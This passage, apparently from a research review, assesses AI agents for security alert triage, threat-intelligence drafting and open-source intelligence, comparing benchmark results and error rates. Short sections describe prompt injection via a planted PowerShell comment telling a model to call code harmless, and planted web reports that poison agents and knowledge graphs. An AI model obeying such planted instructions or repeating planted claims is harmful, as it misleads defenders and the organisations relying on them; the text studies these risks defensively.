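Wei and colleagues did not run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. The second baseline had the same tools as CORTEX, so better tools cannot explain CORTEX's gain over it. But CORTEX made more than twice as many tool calls and used far more tokens, so the improvement could come from extra work as well as from the division of roles.

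The written policies are another possible cause. CORTEX had, for example, the company's rule that a risk score above 1,000 was important. The agent without tools had instructions and worked examples for each workflow, but Wei and colleagues do not say whether either baseline had the exact cut-offs. If analysts used similar cut-offs to decide the original cases, even a single agent given CORTEX's cut-offs would match the labels more often.

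Experiments at another company's SOC suggest that such rules can matter a great deal. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) used analysts' past decisions to write and repeatedly revise an agent's triage instructions. On 100 alerts about stolen password hashes, accuracy rose from 0.217 to 0.907 while the agent continued to escalate every threat. The researchers had developed the instructions on these same alerts, so the figure overstates the accuracy to expect on new ones.

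The best evidence on roles comes from Tsegai and colleagues, who removed agents from AIDA and tested each version on the same 300 alerts:

| Version of AIDA | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

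All versions kept the Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model. The full system scored 0.035 higher than the Strategist alone, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.004 to 0.093, so the extra agents may have added nothing. The full system also used more than five times as many tokens. The Judge made a measurable difference when the Adversary was present. Without the Judge, the Adversary made the final decision, and false positives rose from one to nine.

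The Strategist alone also scored much higher than the best ordinary single agent, which reached 0.744 on the larger set of 1,247 alerts. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of AIDA's advantage seems to come from how one agent gathers evidence. The Strategist must cite evidence for its verdict and treat an empty search as inconclusive. Extra computing alone did not have this effect. One ordinary design, which wrote and answered its own checking questions, used almost as many tokens as AIDA but had the lowest F1 score, 0.371.

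Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, kept the agents' roles the same and changed the model in one of them. Their system has four agents, including one that chooses the questions and one that criticises the conclusion. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless alerts when a small model trained to choose better questions filled the first of these roles, and 16.4% when GPT-5-mini did. The experiment covers only denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, but it shows that two systems with the same division of roles can differ as much as CORTEX and its baselines.

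### Whether better models make the extra agents unnecessary

Outside security, several researchers have found that extra agents help weak models more than strong ones. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) summarises an experiment with 260 configurations, in which extra agents helped when a single agent's accuracy was below about 45% and did harm when it was higher. A new test of this rule on agents that serve users did not settle whether the benefit shrinks as models improve. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that extra agents can do harm because they lose information when they compress what they know into messages.

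The 45% threshold may not carry over to triage, because triage is a choice between two answers, and a system that closed every alert in this test would be right 61% of the time. By the calculation above, CORTEX's single agent with tools was right on about 73% of alerts, so a simple application of the rule would predict that adding agents makes performance worse.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner-executor pair using the same model and tools. The single agent did slightly better on tasks in ServiceNow, a business software platform. The pair did better on 24 tasks in another platform, ERPNext, 13 of them from the hard category, but its advantage shrank with more capable models. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a similar result, in which single agents matched or beat several multi-agent designs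 with the same token budget on questions that require several steps of reasoning. It also warns that copies of one model with different role names do not automatically provide independent evidence. This applies to CORTEX, whose published workflows all use the same model.

Some results for and against dividing work among agents are weak evidence. Merging two agents into one made no difference in *BACGUARD* (2026), a system that blocks unauthorised access to web applications, but fixed rules had decided every incoming request without calling a model. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports usable recommendations in 100% of multi-agent trials and 1.7% of single-agent trials. However, all the trials used the same fictional software failure and a very small model, and the score depended largely on matching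 words and version numbers.

It is not yet clear whether newer models narrow the gap between one agent and several in triage, because Tsegai and colleagues ran the Strategist alone only on GPT-4.1, from April 2025. They found that the full AIDA system reached an F1 score of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but only 0.098 with the older Llama 3.1 8B, so dividing the work did not make up for the weaker model. The investigation system *SherAgent* succeeded in 85.1% of cases with its weakest model, while its SOC baseline reached 61.1% with its strongest. A good procedure can therefore still matter more than the choice of model, whether one agent or several carry it out.

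### Planted instructions, changing rules and human readers

Attackers can write some of the text that a triage agent reads, including file names and commands. An attacker could add a comment to a PowerShell script telling the model to classify the code as harmless. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to such instructions but did not test this. A fixed rule based on a risk score offers some protection, while the PowerShell workflow is more exposed because the model has to read and judge the code. *OpenSec* (2026) presents a test of incident-response agents with deceptive evidence of this kind. It also covers the danger of planted text causing an agent to shut down a healthy system, a risk that CORTEX's triage workflows do not create.

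CORTEX's policies can also go out of date. Chen and colleagues give the example of a malicious address that analysts escalate at first but can ignore once the firewall blocks it. When they tested their own instructions on alerts from a later period, the agent still caught every threat in three of four scenarios, but only 80.7% in the fourth. Wei and colleagues do not say whether their test alerts came from a later period than the cases behind CORTEX's playbooks, so their results may not show how well the system handles such changes.

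They also scored CORTEX's verdicts without giving its reports to analysts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether analysts who read the reports would make better decisions, or would notice that nobody had checked for a VPN in the London case. Tsegai and colleagues likewise left it to future work to study how analysts use AIDA's records and when they overrule AIDA.

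## CyberThreat-Eval: testing AI on the work of threat intelligence analysts

Unlike a triage verdict, which is either right or wrong, an intelligence report makes dozens of separate claims, and a model may get only some of them right. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests language models on a series of tasks from the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts. The analysts start from a stream of news articles, company blogs and other open sources, and say that one incident usually takes several hours to analyse.

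The analysts work in three stages. They choose which articles to investigate, search for more sources on each incident, and draft a report, returning to the search until they find nothing new. The researchers tested four models on each stage: GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on Microsoft's security data. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The tests are still useful for seeing which parts of the work are hard, and other researchers have since tried newer models on similar tasks.

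### Choosing which articles matter

Microsoft's analysts had already sorted 488 articles. A model had to accept those that described an attack and its target in enough detail to investigate, and reject the rest. The researchers ran the test once with a short description of each incident and once with the full article.

The model also had to give each accepted article a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The analysts use a table that combines the type of threat with the target. For example, a phishing campaign against one company scores 2, and one against a whole country scores 1.

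| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, description | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Recall, description | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Precision, full article | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Recall, full article | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Correct priority, description | 57% | 55% | 60% | 59% |
| Correct priority, full article | 57% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

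All four models found nearly every relevant article but also accepted many irrelevant ones. The counts here are worked out from the published rates, which fit a set with 99 relevant articles. Working from the descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 273 articles, 98 of them relevant, and rejected the other 215, only one of which was relevant. This would have left analysts with 44% fewer articles to review, but they would still have had to discard 175 of those left.

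o3-mini accepted fewer articles, 226, but lost nine relevant ones. That is a miss rate of 9%, well above the 2% that Ndichu and colleagues give as the usual tolerance for alert filters. An analyst can quickly discard an irrelevant article but will never see one that the model rejected, so GPT-4o was probably the better filter despite its lower precision.

Every model's precision fell when it read the full article, and GPT-4o used more than three times as many tokens. CyberThreat-Eval does not explain the drop. A long article may mention more things that look like reasons to accept it.

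The models' priority scores were wrong in at least 40% of cases. Anyone who knows the threat and the target can look up the score, so many of these errors probably come from misjudging one of the two. The average deviation from the analysts' scores was +0.45 to +0.68 points. If the researchers subtracted the analyst's score from the model's, the models tended to treat incidents as less urgent than the analysts did.

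In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2026) tested eight models on the related task of assigning threat levels to public records from MISP, a platform for sharing threat intelligence. These models also performed poorly, and fine-tuning raised their F1 scores only to between 0.40 and 0.58.

### Searching for further sources

In the search stage, each model received the web addresses of 55 articles and had to find other pages about the same incidents. A language model then judged whether each page added anything to the original article, such as a date, a malware name or advice on defence.

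| Average per incident | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages processed | 6.22 | 4.93 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Pages with new information | 3.54 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models searched less because they already had more information about the incidents or had become more selective. A more selective model should have found a higher proportion of useful pages, but 22% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's pages added something, compared with about 57% for the original model.

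The scoring gives credit for new information whether or not it is true, so a planted report full of invented details would count as a useful find. It also doesn't account for whether a page is independent of the original article. A news item that repeats a security company's findings and adds one detail gets the same credit as a separate investigation.

More sources do help with the later stages. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) compares methods for extracting attackers' techniques from reports on two large attacks, SolarWinds and XZ Utils. Combining several reports improved F1 by about 26%, and most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. GPT-4o's three or four useful pages per incident would often be too few to reach that point. Even with many reports, the best F1 was 0.786 for SolarWinds and 0.549 for XZ Utils.

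### Indicators and techniques in the draft

A report usually lists indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses, domain names and file hashes that defenders can search for or block. A file hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents and used to identify the file. The report also lists the attackers' techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of named and numbered techniques. The test set contains 1,310 indicators and 1,565 techniques identified by Microsoft's experts.

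| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, indicators | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Precision, techniques | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Recall, techniques | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

More than one in six of the indicators GPT-4o extracted was wrong, though CyberThreat-Eval calls indicator extraction relatively robust. Blocking a wrong address may cut off a legitimate service. The paper also does not report recall for indicators, so it is unclear how many the models missed. o3-mini was slightly more precise than GPT-4o but took 13 times as long.

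Technique mapping went much worse. If the rates apply to all 1,565 techniques together, GPT-4o named about 1,275 and got about 355 right. An analyst would have had to delete about 920 entries and add about 1,210 missing ones, which may be more work than making the list from scratch.

One faulty entry shows how such an error can look in a report:

- Correct: "T1556.004: Modify Authentication Process: Network Device Authentication"
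- Faulty: "T1556.004: Bypass User Account Control"

The number is the same in both, but the faulty entry names a different technique. T1556.004 covers tampering with the login process on devices such as routers, while User Account Control is the Windows feature that asks for permission before a program makes major changes. A defender who went by the number would inspect the routers, and one who went by the name would inspect the Windows machines. Software can catch this error by looking up the number in the catalogue, but a person or another model has to compare the entry with the article to catch a correctly named technique that the attackers never used.

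Models can make similar mistakes with indicators. One model listed a string beginning "96ad4e" as the hash of a malicious file, but it was a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of a program's source code. The two can look identical, so the model needed the article's context to tell them apart.

### Better on causes than on attackers

The models also wrote a profile of the attackers and an explanation of the root cause for each of 412 articles. GPT-4o scored these texts from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution to the source.

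| Average score | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker profile, accuracy | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Attacker profile, comprehensiveness | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Root cause, accuracy | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Root cause, comprehensiveness | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

All four models did better on root causes. An article about an attack usually explains how it worked, so the model can find most of the answer in the text. The article often includes little about who was responsible, so the writer needs outside knowledge. For example, one model described WIRTE only as a group linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang. The experts' version adds that WIRTE has been active since at least 2018, mainly targets governments and financial institutions in the Middle East, and often sends malicious Office documents by email. The model's description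 is correct, but it would do little to help a bank in the region judge its risk.

The apparent benefit of fine-tuning for attacker profiles is doubtful. The scores for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o are the same to within 0.001 on all six criteria, which is very unlikely for two different models. One set of scores may have been copied from the other by mistake.

The judge's scores are also open to some doubt. Chen and colleagues had experts review its decisions on about 100 articles, revised its instructions over two rounds and reached more than 95% agreement. They do not say whether they measured this on fresh articles or how close two scores had to be to count as agreement. The judge measures accuracy against the source article, so a model that repeats an article's mistake can still score 5.

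The researchers chose this method because automatic measures of word overlap can give the worse text a higher score. In their example, experts preferred a long summary of an attack by the Water Gamayun group to a short one, although the short one scored higher on ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure (0.342 compared with 0.306). The long summary's claim that the group has been active since at least April 2024 does not appear in the reference text. The claim may be true, but the example shows that experts can prefer a fuller account even when its source does not support every claim.

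### How TRA checks its drafts

Microsoft's analysts use the Threat Research Agent (TRA), which combines language models with outside databases and expert review. It starts from one article and writes search queries for Bing, Google and Microsoft's own databases. One model filters the results for relevance and another evaluates what is left. TRA then drafts a report with links to its sources.

Checking tools compare the technical details with outside records. They look up indicators in VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus results on files and web addresses, and can also correct the draft's techniques and priority scores. An expert then reviews and corrects the draft and suggests what else to look for. The team uses this feedback to revise the models' instructions, so a correction to one report can improve later ones.

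A published draft about a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software shows the limits of checking file hashes against a database. The draft lists four hashes, one marked as verified in VirusTotal and three as missing from it. A rule that excluded every missing hash would probably exclude the mistaken commit ID, but it would also exclude these three, which could belong to malware too new to be in the database. TRA keeps them with a label and leaves the decision to the analyst.

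Chen and colleagues ran the drafting tests again with TRA around each of the four models:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, indicators | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Precision, techniques | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.21 |
| Recall, techniques | 0.227 → 0.216 | 0.176 → 0.156 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.141 → 0.136 |
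| Attacker profile, accuracy | 1.5 → 2.7 | 3.7 → 3.9 | 3.7 → 3.9 | 2.4 → 3.7 |

Results on indicators improved by 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points. The text of CyberThreat-Eval gives the figure as 26 points, which its own results do not support and may be a misprint for "2–6". The indicator test also took longer with every model, and almost four times as long with GPT-4o.

TRA removed some wrong techniques but also lost some correct ones. GPT-4o's F1 score barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.254, and o3-mini's fell from 0.234 to 0.227. Checks like these cannot recover a technique that the model never listed.

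Scores for attacker profiles improved most, especially for the two models that had started lowest. Scores for root-cause accounts changed little, and a few fell. Neither the database checks nor the expert feedback was tested alone, so the cause of the gains is unclear. GPT-4o with TRA finished the whole technique test in about 12 minutes, so experts probably did not correct drafts during the tests. If so, any benefit from their feedback would have come from instructions revised earlier.

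### A report that impressed its reviewer

In one case, TRA found a detail that the analyst reviewing its work had missed. Attackers had used about 13,000 hijacked MikroTik routers to send malicious email, and TRA reported that many of these routers had come with an administrator account and a blank password. The analyst said in the feedback that they had read several articles about the attack without noticing this.

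The same draft contains errors in its list of techniques. It describes emails carrying a zip file but lists the technique as phishing with a malicious link, although ATT&CK has a separate entry for phishing with an attachment. It also lists the use of valid accounts with high confidence, on the grounds that the attackers had stolen credentials. Elsewhere the draft describes blank passwords and software flaws but doesn't mention stolen credentials. An analyst could find both problems by comparing parts of the draft, without opening a source.

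The draft marks a post by the security company Infoblox as the original source and shows that two of the related articles link to it. Otherwise, a reader might mistake several articles for independent confirmation of one company's findings.

Reviewers also liked having indicators, techniques and advice in one place. One praised how the Ivanti draft handled uncertainty about who was responsible. A reviewer found another draft, on the EAGERBEE malware, convoluted and thought it pulled in "too much". Its section on the attackers names more than ten groups and aliases, some only loosely connected to the incident. The team that built TRA selected these examples and does not say how many corrections a typical draft needs.

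### What multiple-choice scores predict

Models do far better on tests of cybersecurity knowledge. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) built one such test, *CyberMetric*, by having GPT-3.5 write multiple-choice questions from more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers. Other models filtered the questions, and human experts spent over 200 hours checking them. The largest set has 10,000 questions.

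GPT-4o answered 91.25% of 2,000 questions correctly. On a different test of 80 questions, it scored 96.25%, while 19 experienced participants averaged 72.24%. People often compare that average with GPT-4o's score on the 2,000 questions, which understates the gap. The participants had to answer from memory, which is not how analysts work. Two others with no cybersecurity experience scored 87.50% and 83.75%, but they turned out to have used GPT-3.5. Only one experienced participant scored higher than both.

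Answering questions about ATT&CK is different from reading an article and identifying the techniques the attackers used. GPT-4o led the CyberMetric rankings, but its F1 on technique mapping was 0.25 and its attacker profiles received the lowest scores of the four models. The order of the models also changed from task to task, so a team could not have used a single score to choose a model for the whole job. GPT-4o found the most useful pages, its fine-tuned version had the most precise indicators, and o3-mini wrote the best accounts of root causes.

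Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found further problems with the benchmarks. More than 95% of CyberMetric's questions test knowledge rather than analysis. Its instructions also contain a placeholder that disrupted the responses of four models, some of which returned mostly empty answers.

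Other scores depended heavily on how the benchmark counted answers. On one task in CTI-Bench, a set of threat intelligence tests, the model Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the scoring software could read. Both were right, so its official score was 100%, but it would be 0.2% if all 1,000 questions counted. CTI-Bench and another benchmark, AthenaBench, both test whether models can identify attackers, but the agreement between their rankings was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 means the same order. The two benchmarks differ in whether they accept a related group or an alias as correct.

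Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a survey of 74 studies, that no model in CyberThreat-Eval performed acceptably to analysts on complex attacker profiles or report quality. This goes further than Chen and colleagues, who set no threshold for acceptable performance. They conclude that expert-level work remains difficult in some areas, but that models can substantially reduce analysts' workload. Neither CyberMetric nor CyberThreat-Eval measures how many errors remain in a report after an analyst has finished with it.

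### Results with newer models

Newer models have scored higher on technique mapping, but in a different test. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on logs from 45 malware samples, recorded in a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious files). The models had to identify indicators and techniques from raw events instead of a finished article.

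| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, indicators | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Recall, indicators | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Precision, techniques | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Recall, techniques | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

All three reached an F1 of 0.71 or 0.72 on techniques, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4o in Microsoft's test. Newer models probably explain part of the gap, but the inputs and labels also differ, so only a new run of CyberThreat-Eval could show how much models have improved. The models still listed techniques without evidence in the log, and all three missed masquerading, where malware disguises itself as something legitimate, which appeared in 21 of the samples.

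Recall for indicators was low partly because each log had about 33 of them, many of them nearly identical file paths, and the models returned only about ten. The models also tended to report names that looked suspicious and overlook ordinary-looking files that the malware had changed. Vasan and colleagues counted an indicator only if a model found it in at least two of three runs, which may also have removed some correct ones.

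Results on published reports are closer to those GPT-4o had when choosing articles, with high recall and low precision. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) asked two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, to extract attack groups, software vulnerabilities and techniques from full-length reports. Recall was between 0.81 and 0.98, and precision between 0.06 and 0.34. The more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 0.06.

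Most of the unwanted items were names that the source report mentioned only as background. A report on one attack may also mention other groups and older vulnerabilities, and the models listed those too. By Qian's estimate, 66% of the extracted items were background mentions and only 1.2% had no support in the text. Another 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the answer key, so the measured precision was too low. Two language models, not human experts, made these judgements. An analyst who checks only whether a name appears in the source would approve nearly all of the background mentions.

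The models typically rated their confidence in their answers at 80 to 90 or more out of 100, even though at most about a third of the answers were correct. So the "high" confidence beside the stolen credentials in TRA's MikroTik draft gives an analyst little reason to skip the check.

Reports that leave the organisation need further checks. In a survey by Vasan and colleagues, 17 of 18 practitioners said that sharing intelligence without exposing private information was a challenge, and only 3 used language models to produce intelligence from logs. In four incident reports, the researchers hid 92 details that identified an invented victim, then asked language models to remove them. When the instructions put privacy first, Claude Opus 4.8 removed all 92 and only one harmless item, while GPT-5.5 missed one and removed 50 harmless items. When the instructions put usefulness first, the two models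 left in 8 and 10 of the details.

The models also converted findings into STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence between systems. Every file was valid, but the links inside were often wrong. The findings supported 38 links between attack tools, techniques and file hashes. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 48 links, of which 34 were right. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 both included all 38, but GPT-5.5 added 29 unsupported links and GLM 5.2 added 35. A receiving system would accept these files without an error, so an analyst has to check the links before sending the files.

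## Open-source intelligence agents: invented claims and planted sources

By comparing one of TRA's drafts with its sources, an analyst can find a misnamed technique or a claim that no article supports, but not a false claim that comes from the source itself. False sources are a particular danger in open-source intelligence (OSINT) because anyone, including an attacker, can publish a blog post or forum message that an agent searching the web may collect.

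An OSINT agent works in the same loop as a triage agent, but its tools search public data instead of an organisation's own logs. One system in the survey by Palmieri and colleagues can call Shodan and Censys, which catalogue internet-connected devices. It can also call VirusTotal and theHarvester, which gathers email addresses and domain names. An early false result can affect every later search and the final report.

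### One false sentence, two causes

Suppose an agent's report claims that the attack group APT41 operates from Moscow, and links to a blog post. The claim is false, because APT41 is a Chinese state-sponsored group. It could have entered the report in two ways:

- The agent invented it. The blog post describes APT41's attacks but does not mention Moscow.
- Someone planted it. The blog post places APT41 in Moscow, and the agent repeated this correctly.

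A reviewer who opens the link will catch the invented claim, because the page does not mention Moscow. If someone planted the claim in the source, the same reviewer will find it on the page and approve it. A critic agent like Slack's would probably approve it too, because it can look up what a search returned but cannot search further. The automatic judge in CyberThreat-Eval would probably do the same, because it measures accuracy against the source article.

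To catch a planted claim, the reviewer has to find out who published it, how they could know, and whether independent sources agree. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study by Niu, Stillman and Kruspe of 1.96 million tweets from 48 OSINT communities, mainly about the war in Ukraine. It classed about 9% of the content as misinformation. The rate in security reporting may be quite different, but the figure illustrates why independence matters. If 9% of sources were false and their errors were independent, two sources would both be false less than 1% of the time, compared with 9% if the second had copied the first.

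### The one measured hallucination rate

More than 20 of the studies in the survey name hallucination as a concern. Palmieri and colleagues extracted detailed data from 48 of the 74 studies and found only one that had measured how often an OSINT system's final output contained hallucinations. It was *The impact of artificial intelligence on OSINT technologies*, a bachelor's thesis from Luiss Guido Carli University in Rome (Allam, 2025).

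Allam's system uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt, so the model can base its answer on them and cite them. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025 and now several generations old.

On average, about four of the first five documents the search returned were relevant. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.76. Each search scores 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. The answers had a hallucination rate of 4%, citation accuracy of 96% and factual accuracy of 92%. The system completed 89% of its tasks.

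If the hallucination rate and factual accuracy both count claims, 8% of the claims were wrong and at most half of those were hallucinations. The others may have been misreadings, or claims copied correctly from documents that were wrong or out of date. If the tasks the system failed to finish tended to be the hardest, the 4% hallucination rate mostly reflects its performance on easier ones.

The conditions were favourable because the system drew on a private collection that Allam had put together for it. Nobody else can repeat the test, and it did not cover planted documents. Palmieri and colleagues call 4% a floor, meaning the rate would be higher in real use. This is plausible for the same system with less reliable documents, but one thesis is not enough to establish a floor for other systems, and a newer model might do better. Qian estimated that 1.2% of items extracted from threat reports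 were unsupported by the text. That rate is lower, but it covers lists of names rather than finished answers.

Verify-and-Edit, a method in the survey, corrects invented claims by splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, looking up evidence for each and rewriting those that the evidence does not support. It improved the rate of exactly correct answers by 4.5% and 5.9% on two sets of general questions, neither of which involved intelligence reports. Because the method depends on the evidence it retrieves, a planted page could lead it to replace a correct claim with a false one.

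### How errors add up over a report

Even a low error rate can affect most reports, because each report makes many claims. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that a report with *n* claims contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A report with 40 claims and a 4% chance of error in each has about an 80% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96^40). The average report would contain 1.6 errors. If a reviewer caught half of them, about 55% of reports would still contain at least one. For fewer than 10% of reports to contain an error, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.26%.

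This calculation applies to Allam's result only if the 4% is a share of claims. Palmieri and colleagues treat it as one, since they define such a rate as the proportion of fabricated or unsupported assertions in a system's final output. They do not explain how Allam counted assertions or how many answers were tested. If Allam instead counted answers that contain a hallucination, 24 of every 25 answers would have none. Anyone applying the figure to a full report should first check in the thesis what Allam counted.

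Errors in a real report are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that confuses two companies with similar names may get every claim about one of them wrong. Suppose the 40 claims come in eight groups of five, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. With the same 4% error rate, only about 28% of reports would contain an error, but those reports would average nearly six wrong claims. A reviewer who checked a few claims from different parts of a report would be more likely to notice a group of wrong claims than a single one.

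### Fake reports that professionals believed

Palmieri and colleagues emphasize a 2021 experiment at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, in which professionals tried to tell real threat intelligence from machine-written text. The researchers took GPT-2, a small open model with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and trained it for a further 23 hours on security news articles, software vulnerability records and technical reports on attack groups.

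The researchers made each fake by giving the model the first sentence of a real text and having it write the rest. The claim that APT41 is based in Moscow comes from one of these fakes. Another fake was about a plugin for WordPress, the software that runs many websites. The real record described a flaw in all versions before 7.0.1 that let attackers upload files and run their own code. The fake named version 1.2.1 and described a different attack. A site owner who believed it might have left a vulnerable version in place.

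Ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters, with 2 to 30 years of experience and an average of 15, each judged 56 texts of up to 500 words. Half of the texts were real and half were generated. Nobody saw both a real text and the fake based on it. Participants worked alone and could not use a search engine or any other outside source.

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 |
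| Generated texts | 220 | 60 |

The participants believed 79% of the generated texts and 74% of the real ones. They were right in 266 of 560 judgements, or 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The published account also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which appears to be 206 divided by 560 and so leaves out the 60 generated texts that participants recognised.

The fakes that participants recognised had more language errors than the ones they believed. Most fakes mentioned products and attack methods that were unrelated to each other, but participants were likely to believe them anyway if the sentences read smoothly. Participants also tended to reject texts that gave little context.

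The experiment shows how little professionals can tell from reading alone. It does not show that they would fail with their usual tools, since anyone allowed to look up APT41 could quickly find that it is a Chinese group. Palmieri and colleagues go too far when they take the result to suggest that human review is ineffective against deliberate fakes. They also say the fakes circulated on social media, but the experiment's researchers kept them on their own machines.

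The study was also small, with only ten participants. The researchers thanked professionals at US defence contractors for taking part, so the group may not represent analysts elsewhere. The researchers also counted every generated text as fake, although some, such as the APT41 text, were partly accurate.

GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, which make few of the language errors that exposed some of the fakes. A reviewer today would probably find it even harder to recognise a fake by its style, though analysts may also be more suspicious now that machine-written text is common. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) lists a 2023 paper by Song and colleagues that generated fakes with GPT-Neo, a newer open model. Palmieri and colleagues cite no repeat of the test with professionals and call for studies with at least 30 participants.

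### From a planted article to a trusted database

A planted report can do harm even if no analyst reads it. Security teams use software to extract facts from public reports and store them in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as an attack and the techniques the attackers used. The Maryland researchers showed how a fake report affects such a graph.

The researchers started with a fake, generated sentence in which a user clicked an icon to connect to a service page during the SolarWinds attack. One program picked out "clicks an icon" and classed it as an attack technique, and a second linked it to the SolarWinds attack. When the researchers searched the database for attacks that had used this technique, it returned SolarWinds. An analyst who ran the same search would see an ordinary database result, with no sign that it came from a fake sentence.

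An attacker could do more damage with a carefully written fake. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use one to insert particular addresses or program names so that a defence system treats them as harmless, but they had not yet tested this. Their demonstration also used their own extraction software, so it does not show how easily a fake would get into a commercial product.

Attackers can also target the databases that analysts use for checking. The security company McAfee has described a case in which altered versions of a ransomware file were uploaded to VirusTotal. Systems that relied on VirusTotal's data then classed the altered files as the same ransomware. TRA checks indicators against VirusTotal, so its checks can be wrong if VirusTotal's records are wrong.

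The same weakness can affect an agent that reviews its own work. The survey describes a system by Shen and colleagues at Tsinghua University that stores its findings in a knowledge graph and checks later drafts against them. This validation loop could catch a new claim that contradicts earlier findings. But if the planted claim about Moscow were already in the graph, the agent might approve a draft that repeated it and question one that correctly placed APT41 in China. Shen and colleagues published no measurements of how well the check works.

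One defence is to store every fact with its source and a rating of how far that source can be trusted. An analyst who queries the graph can then see that a claim rests on an anonymous post. If the post turns out to be false, the team can find and remove everything that came from it.

### Six students and three small businesses

*OSINT Clinic* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) describes how people used generative AI in real OSINT work. Mukhopadhyay and Kurt Luther, of Virginia Tech, recruited six undergraduates aged 18 to 22 for the 2023–24 academic year, from fields including cybersecurity, computer science, national security and engineering. The students' task was to find security weaknesses in small businesses using only public data, such as exposed servers, leaked passwords and details about employees on social media.

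The project had three stages, and the students helped to design how they would use AI:

- After three months of OSINT training, the students took part in a workshop to identify where their investigations ran into difficulty.
- Over the next two months, they tried out generative AI and features of a collaboration platform in five more workshops, and developed ideas for using them.
- They then investigated three small businesses with the help of prepared AI prompts, and discussed the experience in two focus groups.

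The AI made investigations more efficient, but the project also raised privacy concerns and found that progress was difficult to monitor. Privacy is a concern even when the data is public, because a cloud service may receive investigators' questions and the material they collect. Together these can reveal whom they are investigating and which weaknesses they have found. The difficulty in monitoring progress makes oversight harder, because a supervisor has to know what investigators have already checked to decide where to step in.

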